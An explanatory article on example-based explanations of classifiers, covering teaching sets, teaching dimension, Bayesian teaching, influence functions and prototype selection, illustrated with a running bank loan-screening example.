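# Teaching sets, prototypes and counterfactuals as explanations by example

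## Explaining a classifier by showing examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label a photograph "barn" or "flagpole", or a loan application "approve" or "refuse". Modern classifiers usually learn to do this from thousands of past cases, and what they learn is stored as a great many numerical settings that nobody can read as a rule. An example-based explanation instead shows a person a few inputs with the labels the classifier gives them, and the person works out the rule from these examples.

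Let f be the trained classifier, a function that takes an input and returns a label. Suppose a bank uses f to screen loan applications, and a loan officer wants to know how f classifies them. The bank can run f on any application, real or made up, and still have no short description of what f does. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes a human teacher in the same position. She knows exactly which information she wants from a pile of web documents and can point to good examples of it, but could not write the program that finds it. Both the bank and the teacher can use examples to convey a rule they cannot state.

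The hard part is choosing which examples to show. A teaching set contains examples from which a given learner will infer the rule, prototypes are typical cases, and a counterfactual is a case close to the one of interest that gets a different label. None of them requires technical knowledge. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users such as bankers and doctors, lists prototypical and counterfactual examples among twelve forms of explanation that a layperson can follow. All three methods show the officer only labelled inputs, but she has to draw a different kind of conclusion from each.

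### The labels must be those of f

A past loan has a true label, which comes from the bank's record of whether the borrower repaid, and a label predicted by f, and the two can differ. An explanation of f should use only the predicted label. If the officer sees an application marked "good" because the borrower repaid, but f would have classified it as bad, she learns about borrowers but is misled about f. She may well be looking at examples to find f's mistakes, and showing true labels instead of predicted ones would hide them.

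People who are given no explanation of an image classifier tend to assume that it labels photographs as they would. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed participants photographs and asked them to predict which of two categories the classifier ResNet-50 had chosen. One photograph showed a barn that the classifier had labelled a flagpole. The 76 participants who received no explanation mostly chose the category they saw themselves. They predicted the classifier's answer correctly in 85% of the cases where it was right, but in only 33% of the cases where it was wrong. The test contained twice as many errors as correct answers, so their overall score was 50%, the same as random guessing. The same habit would have scored well on an ordinary mix of photographs, where the classifier is mostly right.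 A high score on such a mix would therefore be little evidence that participants understood the classifier.

This kind of test is a forward simulation. A person predicts the label f will give to each new input, and the experimenter compares those predictions with f's labels. The score doesn't depend on the true labels, so someone can name every barn correctly and still do badly if f often mislabels barns.

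### Faithfulness, coverage and simplicity

Faithfulness is how closely the rule that the learner infers agrees with f. (Much of the literature calls it fidelity.) *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives the standard count, here with r for the inferred rule and E for a set of test inputs:

faithfulness = (number of inputs x in E for which r(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs in E)

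In that paper, r is a decision tree, which anyone can run. A rule in a person's head is harder to determine, and forward simulation is the usual method.

Suppose f approves an application when the yearly income is at least 30,000 and existing debts are below 10,000. The officer does not know this. She sees three applications:

- income 45,000, debts 2,000: approved
- income 31,000, debts 4,000: approved
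- income 29,000, debts 3,000: refused

She concludes that f approves anyone who earns 30,000 or more. Of the next hundred applications, twelve come from people who earn that much but have heavy debts. She predicts approval for all twelve, but f rejects them. Her predictions match f's on the other 88, so her rule has a faithfulness of 88%. The same rule would do much worse at a bank where half the well-paid applicants had heavy debts, so a faithfulness figure means little without knowing which inputs are in E. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees* addresses this with a second version of the measure, which weights inputs by how likely they are to occur.

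Coverage is how much of f's behaviour the learner can learn from the examples. All three applicants above had small debts, so the examples give no information about how f treats people with large debts. A more careful officer might have said that f requires an income of 30,000 from people with small debts and that she couldn't tell about the rest. Every prediction she made would then have been right, but coverage would have been no better. One more example (income 45,000, debts 15,000, refused) would improve coverage and probably her rule too.

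Simplicity is how little the learner has to take in, which depends on the number of examples and the complexity of each. Three applications with two figures each are easy to take in, but real application forms are longer. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) points out that people recognise the content of a photograph at once but have to read a table row with 500 columns value by value, which soon exceeds what working memory can hold. A handful of such rows may be harder to learn from than a page of small pictures. The simplicity of examples is the main subject of *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI*, a University of Bergen research project with partners in Valencia.

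Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treat an explanation as an attempt to bring a person's beliefs closer to what the model does, and describe a series of explained cases as a curriculum. A longer and more intricate curriculum gives a more complete explanation but puts a heavier load on the learner. They also stress that every method of explanation contains some model of the learner, even if its designers never wrote one down. The officer's three examples locate the income threshold fairly precisely for someone who already expects f to have one, but someone who suspects that f decides by postcode would learn much less from them.

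### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one decision. An applicant whom f has refused wants to know about her own application, which the literature calls the query. A global explanation concerns f as a whole, and an auditor needs one to decide whether the bank should use f at all. Counterfactuals are local, because "close" only has meaning relative to a query. Teaching sets for the whole rule of f are global. Prototypes can be used for either kind of explanation. A few typical approvals and refusals give an overview of the classes, and the typical case nearest to the query can be given as a reason for the decision on that query.

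The distinction between local and global explanations is not sharp. Enough local explanations, well spread out, show how f behaves overall, which is the idea behind a curriculum. People also generalise from a single case, whether or not the designer wanted them to. An applicant who hears that 2,000 more in income would have changed her result may tell her brother that he needs 2,000 more too, and the explanation includes nothing about which other cases it applies to.

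### Real cases or invented ones

Designers also have to choose where the examples come from. In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) call an example natural if it comes straight from the training data and generated if some procedure constructed it. They favour natural examples because a real case is plausible by definition, and retrieving it does not require a second opaque model to explain the first. Generated examples can be very implausible. Karolczak and Stefanowski mention that a naive search for counterfactuals produces cases like a ten-year-old with a PhD.

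In a thinly populated region of the data, however, the closest natural example may be far from the query and differ from it in many respects at once, whereas a generated example can differ in just the one respect that matters. Even when a generated applicant is impossible, like the ten-year-old with the PhD, f does assign it a label, and that label is a fact about f. But the officer is then studying a region of the input space that no real application will ever occupy, and she may not realise this when the oddity is less obvious.

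### The families of example-based explanation

Poché and colleagues sort natural examples mainly by how they relate to the query, the data and the model. The table follows their scheme and adds teaching sets, which come from the separate literature on machine teaching.

| Family | What one selects | Relative to what | What it should convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | The existing cases closest to the query | The query | f treats this case as it treats others like it |
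| Counterfactuals | The closest input to which f gives a different label | The query | What would have had to differ for another result |
| Semi-factuals | An input far from the query to which f still gives the same label | The query | How much could differ without changing the result |
| Influential instances | Training points whose removal would change f most | The training process | Which data made f what it is |
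| Prototypes with criticisms | Typical cases, plus cases that the typical ones represent badly | The data | What a class looks like, and where that picture fails |
| Teaching sets | Labelled examples that lead a learner to the rule of f | A learner | The rule itself |

*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates semi-factuals with a refused applicant who learns that the bank would still have said no if their credit score had been slightly better. The paper defines a semi-factual as the farthest point in the data with the same label as the query. Taken literally, that could be an applicant with no income, whose refusal would reveal nothing about the effect of credit scores. Poché and colleagues therefore want a semi-factual to lie in the direction of the nearest part of the decision boundary, where the label given by f changes.

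The oldest and most intuitive idea is to show similar examples, the past cases nearest to the query. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) paraphrases a prototype explanation as "you were classified like these cases", which describes similar examples equally well. However, similar examples depend on the query, whereas prototypes are a fixed set chosen to represent the data.

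The difficulty is deciding what "nearest" means. The simplest choice is the distance between the raw inputs, ‖x − x′‖, so that two applications are similar if their figures are similar. But this distance doesn't depend on f. If the bank replaced f with a quite different classifier, the officer would see the same neighbours, and she could notice the change only if their labels differed. Many methods therefore measure distance inside the model. One computes ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖, where g(x) is the vector of values in a neural network's last hidden layer, just before it outputs a label. Others weight each feature by how much f relies on it, or compare maps of which features mattered for each case. According to Poché and colleagues, it remains unclear whether any of these is better than the rest.

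Even a well-chosen neighbour can mislead. If both items are red and round, the person may think the model used colour when it used shape. The nearest case may also have a different label under f, because some methods don't check that the labels match. Poché and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw, since a similar example should reassure the user and this one confuses her. But for someone trying to infer f's rule, such a neighbour is more useful than a dozen with the same label, because it is in effect a counterfactual and shows that the decision boundary is close by.

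### What caused the model and what explains it

Influential instances are the training records whose removal would most change the performance of the classifier f on the query, if f were retrained from the start without them, one at a time. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) write the score of a record z as the loss on the query when f is trained without z minus the loss when it is trained with z, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A positive score means that training on z improved f's performance on the query. Exact scores would take one retraining per record, so researchers estimate them with influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the loss to work out how the settings of f would shift if z counted for slightly less. The mathematics assumes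 conditions that neural networks usually violate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, add that even the exact score is unreliable, since it varies with the randomness of retraining and tends to miss effects that records have only as a group. They tested the estimates on language models rather than classifiers. They trained one model on a full body of text and another on the same text without the sentences they had identified as containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, which let them check where the first model had learned it. They then checked whether the influence scores identified the removed sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact.

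Even perfect scores would be a poor guide to what the loan officer should see. If f learned its income threshold from fifty near-identical applications, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each would score close to zero, yet seeing a single one might be just what she needs. Outliers have the opposite problem. Poché and colleagues note that influence functions give more weight to training points with a high loss. Mislabelled records are likely to be among these points. Such a record affects f through its recorded label, which may differ from the label f now gives it, so it can help shape f and still be a false example of f's rule. The officer may also learn a great deal from an application outside the training set, which has no influence on f.

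The literature does not always distinguish examples that influence the explainee from examples that influenced the model. In the image experiment, Yang and colleagues describe explanation by examples as showing training data with a high impact "on the inference of the explainee". In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization*, published the same year, Yang and colleagues describe it as showing cases that "strongly influenced the model's inference". Nguyen and colleagues used ten interviews with practitioners to find out who would find it useful to trace predictions to training data. They identified the key users as the people who build models, rather than those who work with the finished product, and then surveyed 31 people about what developers need. Unlike the loan officer, who has to use f as it is, a developer can delete a bad record and retrain.

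## Teaching sets: examples chosen so that a learner infers the rule

A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that fits the target rule and no other rule the learner would consider. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) credits the idea to three groups who arrived at it independently: Shinohara and Miyano in 1991, Anthony and colleagues in 1992, and Goldman and Kearns in 1995.

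Let X be a finite set of possible inputs and H the hypothesis class, a finite set of rules that each give every input a label. The classifier f is one of the rules in H. A set S of inputs, shown with the labels f gives them, is a teaching set for f if

for every rule h in H other than f, there is an x in S with h(x) ≠ f(x).

The teaching dimension of f is the number of examples in its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of the class H is the largest teaching dimension of any rule in H.

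This learner is very cautious. She keeps every rule consistent with the examples, meaning every rule that gives each example the label shown, and settles on an answer only when a single rule remains. In the Bergen project on explainable AI, as the Research Council of Norway describes it, the learner is the human user and the target is the opaque model or a part of it. Teaching only a part can make sense when the whole model is too intricate to teach. For example, a bank's classifier may be far too complex for a loan officer to learn in full, but she could pick up the rule it follows for self-employed applicants from a few cases.

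### Each example eliminates rules

Suppose f approves exactly those applicants who have a steady job. The officer suspects that a single yes-or-no fact decides approval, and she is considering seven: having a steady job, owning a home, being married, having savings, being over 40, living in the city and having a degree. The bank can show her three past applications.

| | Job | Home | Married | Savings | Over 40 | City | Degree | f | Rules eliminated |
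|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | approved | home, married, savings, over 40 |
| Ben | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | approved | home, married, city |
| Carla | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | refused | savings, over 40, degree |

Ana doesn't own a home and f approved her, so f can't be the rule "approve homeowners". The bank needs a set of applications that together rule out all six wrong rules. Ben's and Carla's applications do this together, and no single application does, so the teaching dimension of f with this pile of applications is two.

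This is the set-cover problem from computer science. Given a collection of sets, one looks for the fewest that together contain every element. Here the elements are the wrong rules, and each application stands for the set of rules it eliminates. The usual method is greedy:

1. List all the wrong rules.
2. Choose the example that eliminates the most rules still on the list.
3. Cross those rules off.
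4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The greedy method starts with Ana, who eliminates four rules. The bank then needs both Ben and Carla to eliminate the remaining two, "city" and "degree", so it ends up with three examples instead of two. With n wrong rules, the greedy set is at most 1 + ln n times as large as the smallest one, or about 7.9 times as large for a thousand wrong rules. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* notes that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance.

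Listing all the rules is a worse problem in practice. If the officer also considers rules that combine conditions on 20 yes-or-no facts, then for each fact a rule can require it, require its absence or ignore it, which gives 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion.

### From a handful of examples to every input

How many examples a rule needs depends heavily on what else is in H. Suppose the inputs are points on a grid with d numerical features, and the rule f approves an input exactly when each feature lies within its own range, so the approved inputs form a box. The officer knows that f has this form but not what the ranges are. Two approved applications at opposite corners show her that the box contains everything between them. One refused application just beyond each of the box's 2d faces shows her that it extends no further, for a total of 2d + 2 examples.

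The bank needs all of these examples if the box contains more than one point and doesn't touch the edge of the grid. Without the refusal beyond a given face, the box could be one step longer in that direction. With only one approved application, the box could consist of that single point. A rule with ranges for income, debts and loan amount therefore takes eight examples, and one with twenty features takes 42, however fine the grid is.

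A classifier that refuses everybody is at the other extreme. Suppose the officer thinks that f either refuses everyone or approves exactly one of 10,000 possible applications. To convince her that f refuses everyone, the bank has to show her all 10,000 refusals, because any application it leaves out might be the one f approves. The teaching dimension of this class is thus 10,000, the number of inputs. Yet each of the other 10,000 rules takes just one example, the application it approves, so the average over the class is slightly below two. A class can therefore have a large teaching dimension even when nearly all its rules are easy to teach.

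The same difficulty arises with real classifiers, which may well have a few odd exceptions. No small set of examples can rule these out for a learner who takes every possible exception seriously, so any short explanation by examples relies on the learner finding most exceptions too implausible to consider.

### Continuous inputs

If incomes can take any value, no finite set of examples can teach the cautious learner the exact rule. However close together the bank chooses the incomes of an approved and a refused applicant, there is a gap between them, and the decision boundary could be at infinitely many points in that gap.

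Approximate teaching accepts any inferred rule that disagrees with f on at most a small share ε of inputs. The 2d + 2 examples for a box still work, and the bank moves them closer to the faces for a smaller ε. Choosing examples can greatly reduce the number needed. For a single cut-off on a line and an error of 0.001, *An Overview of Machine Teaching* says the learner needs around 1,000 examples if they are random, about 10 if it chooses what to ask about, and two if a teacher chooses them.

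Dasgupta and colleagues describe another way to make the problem finite. The teacher draws a sample of inputs from the population on which people will use f and then teaches f exactly on that sample. The sample size has to be of the order of v/ε, where v is the VC dimension of H. This dimension measures how flexible the class is, and equals the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. With high probability, any rule in H that agrees with f on the whole sample disagrees with it on at most a share ε of the population. The teacher can treat rules that give identical labels on the sample as one, which leaves a finite number of rules, so set cover applies as before. However, the sample may contain no cases from a rare group, so the officer could end up with a rule that agrees with f on 99% of applicants but is wrong about every applicant over ninety.

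### Learners who prefer some rules to others

The cautious learner needs so many examples because she has no reason to prefer any of the rules that remain, but most learners do have a reason. A support vector machine, a standard learning program, puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. A teacher can therefore teach it any flat boundary exactly with two examples, one on each side, placed so that the boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle. This works in any number of dimensions and with continuous inputs. Infinitely many other boundaries also separate the two points, but the program always picks this one. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a given data set is unlikely to contain such a pair, so a teacher would usually have to construct it.

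Preference-based teaching generalizes this idea. Teacher and learner share a ranking of the rules in H, and the learner adopts the highest-ranked rule that fits the examples, so the examples only have to rule out the rules ranked above f. If the officer assumes that f refuses everyone until she sees an approval, the bank needs no examples to teach that rule and only one to teach any rule that makes a single exception. This reduces the teaching dimension from 10,000 to one.

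Choosing examples also helps with rules that combine several conditions. Suppose that f approves people who have a job and no past default, and that four other yes-or-no facts on the form don't matter. The cautious learner needs four examples. Two approved applicants who differ on all four irrelevant facts show her that f ignores those facts. Two refusals, one of someone who fails only the job condition and one of someone who fails only the default condition, show her that f requires both. If the officer instead always adopts the strictest rule that fits, two approvals that differ on every irrelevant fact are enough, whether there are four such facts or forty, because the two applicants share only the job and the clean record.

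But if the officer prefers the most lenient rule that fits, she will infer from the same two approvals that f approves everybody. The smaller teaching set works only if the bank is right about how she ranks the rules.

The teacher and learner could also cheat by numbering all the rules and inputs and agreeing that showing input 17 means rule 17, whatever label the input has. Every rule would then need only one example. Theorists call this collusion, and *An Overview of Machine Teaching* counts preference-based teaching among the models that avoid it, even in the strictest sense in the literature. Such a code would be useless to the officer because she would need a numbered list of the rules, which the bank can't give her.

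A learner's ranking of rules can come from probabilities. Simon and Telle (2024), in *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, study learners who have a prior probability for each rule and a likelihood for each observation under that rule. A MAP learner picks the rule with the highest probability after seeing the examples, and an MLE learner picks the rule under which the examples are most likely. If every rule that fits the examples makes them equally likely, the MAP learner is a preference-based learner who ranks rules by prior probability.

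### Bayesian teaching

Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, keep all the learner's probabilities instead of only her top choice. The teacher picks a set of examples S with probability

P_T(S | f) = P_L(f | S) · P(S) / Σ P_L(f | S′) · P(S′)

where the sum runs over every set S′ that the teacher could have chosen.

P_L(f | S) is the probability that the learner assigns to f after seeing S. By Bayes' rule, it depends on how plausible the learner found f beforehand and on how well S fits f compared with its rivals. P(S) is the teacher's bias towards certain kinds of sets, such as small ones. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

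Say the officer considers three rules. She gives "homeowners" a probability of 0.6, and "people with a job" and "people with a degree" 0.2 each. The true rule is "people with a job". The bank will show her one of three approved applications and has no preference among them. She drops any rule that doesn't fit the application and rescales the probabilities of the others.

| Approved applicant | Rules left | P_L(f \| S) | Probability that the bank picks it |
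|---|---|---|---|
| job, degree, no home | job, degree | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50 | 0.53 |
| job, home, no degree | job, home | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.26 |
| job, home, degree | all three | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The first two applications eliminate one rule each, so the greedy set-cover method would score them equally. Bayesian teaching favours the one that eliminates the rule the officer wrongly believes. In this respect it suits explanation better than counting eliminated rules does, because explanations don't need examples to correct misconceptions that nobody has.

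The bank still picks the third, useless application about a fifth of the time, because it chooses at random using the probabilities the formula gives. Yang and Shafto say this distinguishes their method from the usual machine teaching, which deterministically selects the best set. They also describe the computation as a serious obstacle, because the number of candidate sets grows rapidly with their size. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five examples from a thousand. They approximate the computation with Monte Carlo methods, which sample candidate sets instead of going through them all.

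### Learners who know how the teacher chose

Yang and Shafto present their formula as a one-step approximation of earlier models in which teacher and learner reason about each other. In those models, the learner also considers why the teacher chose these examples over others, and she gives more weight to a rule if someone teaching it would have been likely to choose them.

Knowing how examples are chosen can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs, as recent theory on contrastive examples shows. In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) analyse a learner who asks about an input and receives its label together with the closest input that has the opposite label. If she knows that this second input is the closest, she can infer from one answer that every input nearer to her query has the same label as the query.

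Two queries are enough to identify a box exactly, in any number of dimensions. The learner first asks about the point where every feature has its lowest possible value. If f refuses it, the closest approved point, measured by the sum of the differences in each feature, is the lowest corner of the box. She then asks about the point where every feature is at its highest and gets the opposite corner. Without the contrastive examples, the number of queries would grow with the number of features and with the precision she wants.

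Most of the gain comes from the guarantee that the contrastive example is the closest one. Mansouri and colleagues also study a version in which the learner names a radius and receives any input of the opposite label within it. The number of queries then grows again with the precision, even for a single cut-off. If teacher and learner may instead agree on any selection rule, one query can identify any rule in a countably infinite class over a countably infinite set of inputs, because the contrastive example then works as a code. This is the same trick as the numbered list, so Mansouri and colleagues concentrate on natural rules for choosing examples, such as closeness.

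*Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (2026) replaces the perfect contrastive example with one that may be inaccurate, and more so the further the query lies from the decision boundary. According to the paper, the drastic savings of the ideal model may not be attainable in practice. An officer is even worse off if she isn't told how the bank picks its cases. If she assumes a refused application is the closest possible one when it is only the closest in the archive, she will put the boundary in the wrong place.

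### Trading complexity against disagreement

A bank explaining f to a busy officer doesn't need her to learn it perfectly. It needs a set of examples that she can take in and that makes her mostly right. The objective for this purpose is to choose the set S that minimises

Σ δ(x) + λ · D(r_S, f)

where the sum runs over the examples x in S.

The first term is the total complexity of the examples. Each example x has a complexity δ(x), which could be the number of figures on an application form or the number of objects in a picture. If every δ(x) is one, the term equals the number of examples. If the bank allows no disagreement, the smallest possible value of this term is the teaching size of f.

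In the second term, r_S is the rule that the learner infers from S, and D(r_S, f) is the disagreement between r_S and f, which is one minus the faithfulness. The bank needs a model of the officer to work out r_S. According to Yang and colleagues, much of the literature on explainable AI builds its model of the learner into a loss function, a formula that measures how bad an explanation is.

The weight λ determines how much complexity the bank will accept for less disagreement. At λ = 100, it is worth adding one unit of complexity to remove one percentage point of disagreement. To see the effect, let an application with two figures have a complexity of two, and suppose that the bank has four options:

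| Examples shown | Complexity | Disagreement | Total at λ = 10 | λ = 25 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% | **4** | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Three | 6 | 12% | 7.2 | **9** | 18 | 126 |
| Four | 8 | 5% | 8.5 | 9.25 | **13** | 58 |
| Ten | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 | **20** |

When the weight λ is low, the best choice is to show no examples. As λ rises, the best choice becomes three examples, then four, then ten. The right weight depends on how serious the officer's mistakes are and how much time she has, so the mathematics alone does not determine it.

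Balancing the two is older than its use for explanation. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* weighs the learner's future loss against the teacher's effort. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* puts its weight η on the effort instead of on the disagreement. This is equivalent, with λ = 1/η, but a larger η means a shorter explanation. It also gives two versions without a weight. The teacher can set the largest acceptable disagreement and minimize effort, or set a limit on effort and minimize disagreement. A limit on effort is probably more natural for people, because it is easier to say that an officer will look at five applications than to say how many figures a percentage point of disagreement is worth.

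### When the teacher does not know the learner

All these methods require the teacher to know something about the learner: which rules she considers, how she ranks them or what probabilities she gives them. Usually the teacher doesn't know this, and small errors can matter. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* gives the example of a program that estimates the slope of a line and shrinks its estimates towards zero by an amount that depends on a setting. To teach a slope of 1 when the setting is 1, the teacher shows a single point at x = 1 and deliberately gives it the value 2, to compensate for the shrinkage. A program with the setting at 2 infers a slope of two thirds from the same point. (A bank explaining f couldn't use this trick in any case, since it has to show the labels that f really gives.)

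People also differ from one another. *I-CEE* (2023), which fits explanations of image classifiers to the user's expertise, criticizes earlier work on Bayesian teaching for treating all users as the same learner. When a whole class must learn from one set, generally no set teaches every student perfectly. The teacher can then choose the set that is best for the worst-off student or for the average one.

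Which examples are close to the decision boundary depends on the feature the learner looks at, so examples that are enough for one learner may not be enough for another. Dasgupta and colleagues show this with a construction that works like this for three features. Each applicant has three scores. The classifier f approves (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and refuses the same three with minus signs. The learner believes that f applies a cut-off to just one of the scores, and the teacher doesn't know which one. If it were the first score, (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3) would be enough, because their first scores are the closest to the true cut-off at zero. But if the teacher leaves out (1, 2, 3), the other two approved applicants both have a first score of 2, so a learner who looks at the first score may put the cut-off at 1.5 and wrongly refuse the missing applicant. Each of the other five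 examples is needed for the same reason, so the teacher has to show all six, although two would be enough if the teacher knew which score the learner looked at.

With k scores, the teacher needs all 2k applicants instead of two. In this sense, a teacher who neither knows the learner nor interacts with her can do no better than give random examples. If the inputs are a random sample just large enough to learn from, the teacher may have to show the whole sample, in which case choosing examples gains nothing. This is a worst-case result, and a teacher who has a fair idea of what people look at in a loan application should do better.

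Dasgupta and colleagues repair the problem by letting the teacher give the learner quizzes. The teacher starts by giving every input the same small weight, 1/|X|, and a random threshold. Then each round goes as follows:

1. The learner labels all the inputs by her current rule, and the teacher notes which ones she gets wrong. If there are none, the teaching is over.
2. As long as the total weight of those inputs is below one, the teacher keeps doubling their weights.
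3. When the weight of an input passes its threshold for the first time, the teacher shows that input to the learner with the label f gives it.

Inputs that the learner repeatedly gets wrong gain weight and are the most likely to become examples. The teacher does not need to know H. If t is the size of the smallest teaching set, the expected number of examples is at most on the order of t · log |X| · log |H|. With t = 2, a thousand inputs, a thousand rules and a 90% chance of success, the exact bound in the paper is about 211 examples, far fewer than the thousand inputs but far more than the two in the smallest teaching set.

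In practice, teaching sets can be much smaller than the bound. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method with a support vector machine as the learner on 4,000 artificial points forming two half-moons, and it found a teaching set of 19 points in five rounds. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, it needed 4,445. They stopped each run once the learner's accuracy was within 0.01 of what it reached with all the data, which is a looser test than agreement on every input. A set of 4,445 digits is too large for a person to study to understand a classifier, but the result is useful for shrinking a training set.

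The quizzes are the larger burden for a human learner, because the officer would have to label every application in the pile in every round. Dasgupta and colleagues say that the method is better for teaching machines than humans. They also prove that a teacher who doesn't know H must ask about or show every application in the pile, because the learner might hold a rule that is wrong only about the one left out.

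They also give a gentler protocol, in which the learner may answer "don't know". The teacher goes through the inputs once in random order and gives the label only when the learner is unsure. But the learner has to answer "don't know" whenever any two of her remaining rules give different labels, and people aren't that careful. An officer who has jumped to a wrong conclusion would answer confidently and never receive the example she needs.

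### Learners who make mistakes

A teacher who knows exactly which rules the learner considers may still fail, because the learner can misjudge whether an example fits a rule. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, call this misjudgment a deductive error. Suppose the target rule is "numbers ending in 7" and the learner also considers "prime numbers". Showing 27 as a number that fits the target rule should eliminate "prime numbers", but a learner who thinks 27 is prime will keep that rule. Showing 13 as a number that doesn't fit the target rule also eliminates "prime numbers", and is less likely to fail because hardly anybody doubts that 13 is prime.

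Mistakes are disastrous for a learner who crosses rules off for good. If she misjudges one check in ten, independently each time, the true rule survives the six examples for a two-dimensional box with a probability of only 0.9⁶, or 53%. It is safer to pick the rule that seems to fit the most examples, but even then she may go wrong. Telle and colleagues therefore ask less of a teaching set:

P[ sim(r_S, f) ≥ q ] ≥ p

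Here sim(r_S, f) is the faithfulness of the inferred rule. With q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the set has to lead the learner, at least nine times out of ten, to a rule that is at least 95% faithful. For given p and q, a learner who makes more errors needs a larger set.

The learner may also keep making errors after the teaching ends. Telle and colleagues distinguish teaching for identification, where she only has to name the rule and somebody else applies it without error, from teaching for employment, where she applies it herself. Forward simulation measures how well she applies the rule, so an officer who has correctly worked out f's rule can still get a low score because she misapplies it.

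The researchers tested the effect of deductive errors with a small language model, GPT-5-nano, as the learner. The possible rules were "multiples of k" for k = 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the examples were numbers up to 1,000. They first asked the model 20 times for each number and each k whether k divides the number, and took the share of wrong answers as the deductive error. Then they gave it single numbers, each divisible by only one of the five, and asked it 100 times which one. When the deductive error was low, the model named the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time, and often never. With the other numbers it was often wrong more than half the time, and sometimes always. The model also did well on some numbers with a high deductive error, perhaps because it can spot a multiple of 5 without checking 7 at all. When the teaching set consisted of one number that fits the rule and one that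 doesn't, the model made more mistakes overall and the link with deductive error was weaker.

The researchers used a weak model with minimal reasoning because stronger models rarely make errors on this task. People make errors of this kind too, but not necessarily on the same examples, so a bank would have to measure which applications its own officers misread.

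## Prototypes: examples chosen because they are typical

Prototypes are a few applications chosen to represent the rest. To choose them, the bank needs only a collection of applications and a measure of how similar any two are. This is much easier than choosing a teaching set, which requires knowing which rules the loan officer considers. However, the bank selects prototypes without checking what the officer will infer from them.

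Take nine applicants with small debts. The classifier f refuses the four who earn 15,000, 18,000, 21,000 and 29,000. It approves the five who earn 32,000, 34,000, 45,000, 56,000 and 58,000. The cut-off is still 30,000, and the officer doesn't know it.

### Keeping every case close to a prototype

The k-medoids method fixes the number of prototypes in advance and chooses the set S that minimises

Σ min d(x, z)

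where the sum runs over all cases x, and the minimum is the distance d from x to the nearest prototype z in S. If the bank wants two prototypes for the five approvals and measures distance by income, it can choose 34,000 and 56,000. The distances are then 2,000, 0, 11,000, 0 and 2,000, for a total of 15,000, and no other pair has a smaller total. Each prototype is a real applicant, whereas an average of several applicants may describe nobody.

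Facility location is the same idea expressed with similarities. The name comes from the problem of placing depots so that every customer has one nearby. The bank chooses S to maximise

F(S) = Σ max s(x, z)

where s(x, z) is the similarity of x to z, and each case again counts only its best match in S. If similarity is a constant minus distance, the best sets are the same as for k-medoids.

As with teaching sets, the usual method is a greedy one that repeatedly adds the case that raises F most. This works fairly well because F has diminishing returns, meaning that a new prototype never adds more to a set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, gives a 1978 result by Nemhauser and colleagues. If a function has diminishing returns, starts at zero and never falls as the set grows, the greedy set achieves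 at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

For the five approvals, suppose similarity is 30 minus the distance in thousands. The greedy method starts with 45,000, the middle value. Whichever applicant it adds next, F reaches 124, which is 92% of the best pair's 135 and well above the guarantee. But the total distance is 26,000 instead of 15,000, or 73% more. If the constant were 300 instead of 30, the greedy set would reach 99% of the best value with the same prototypes. A set can therefore meet the guarantee and still have a much larger total distance than the best set.

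### Covering one class without covering the other

Neither formula looks at labels. The bank can apply them to the approvals and the refusals separately, but the prototypes of one class then take no account of where the other class lies. Bien and Tibshirani's set-cover method does take account of it. As Poché and colleagues describe it, the method draws a ball of the same fixed radius around every prototype. A case is covered if it lies in the ball of a prototype from its own class, and wrongly covered if it lies in the ball of a prototype from another class. The method minimises

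U + W + c · |S|

where U is the number of uncovered cases, W is the number of wrongly covered cases, |S| is the number of prototypes and c is the cost of each prototype.

An earlier method made each ball as large as possible, so that a single prototype could represent a large and varied class. The fixed radius allows such a class to have several prototypes, but the user has to choose the radius. If it is tiny, nearly every case needs its own prototype, and if it is large, the balls reach far into the other class.

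With a radius of 4,000 and a penalty c between zero and one for each prototype, the best prototypes for the nine applicants are 18,000 (refused) and 34,000, 45,000 and 56,000 (approved). They leave only the refusal at 29,000 uncovered. If the bank made that applicant a prototype too, its ball would wrongly cover the approval at 32,000, so the bank would add another penalty and still have one error.

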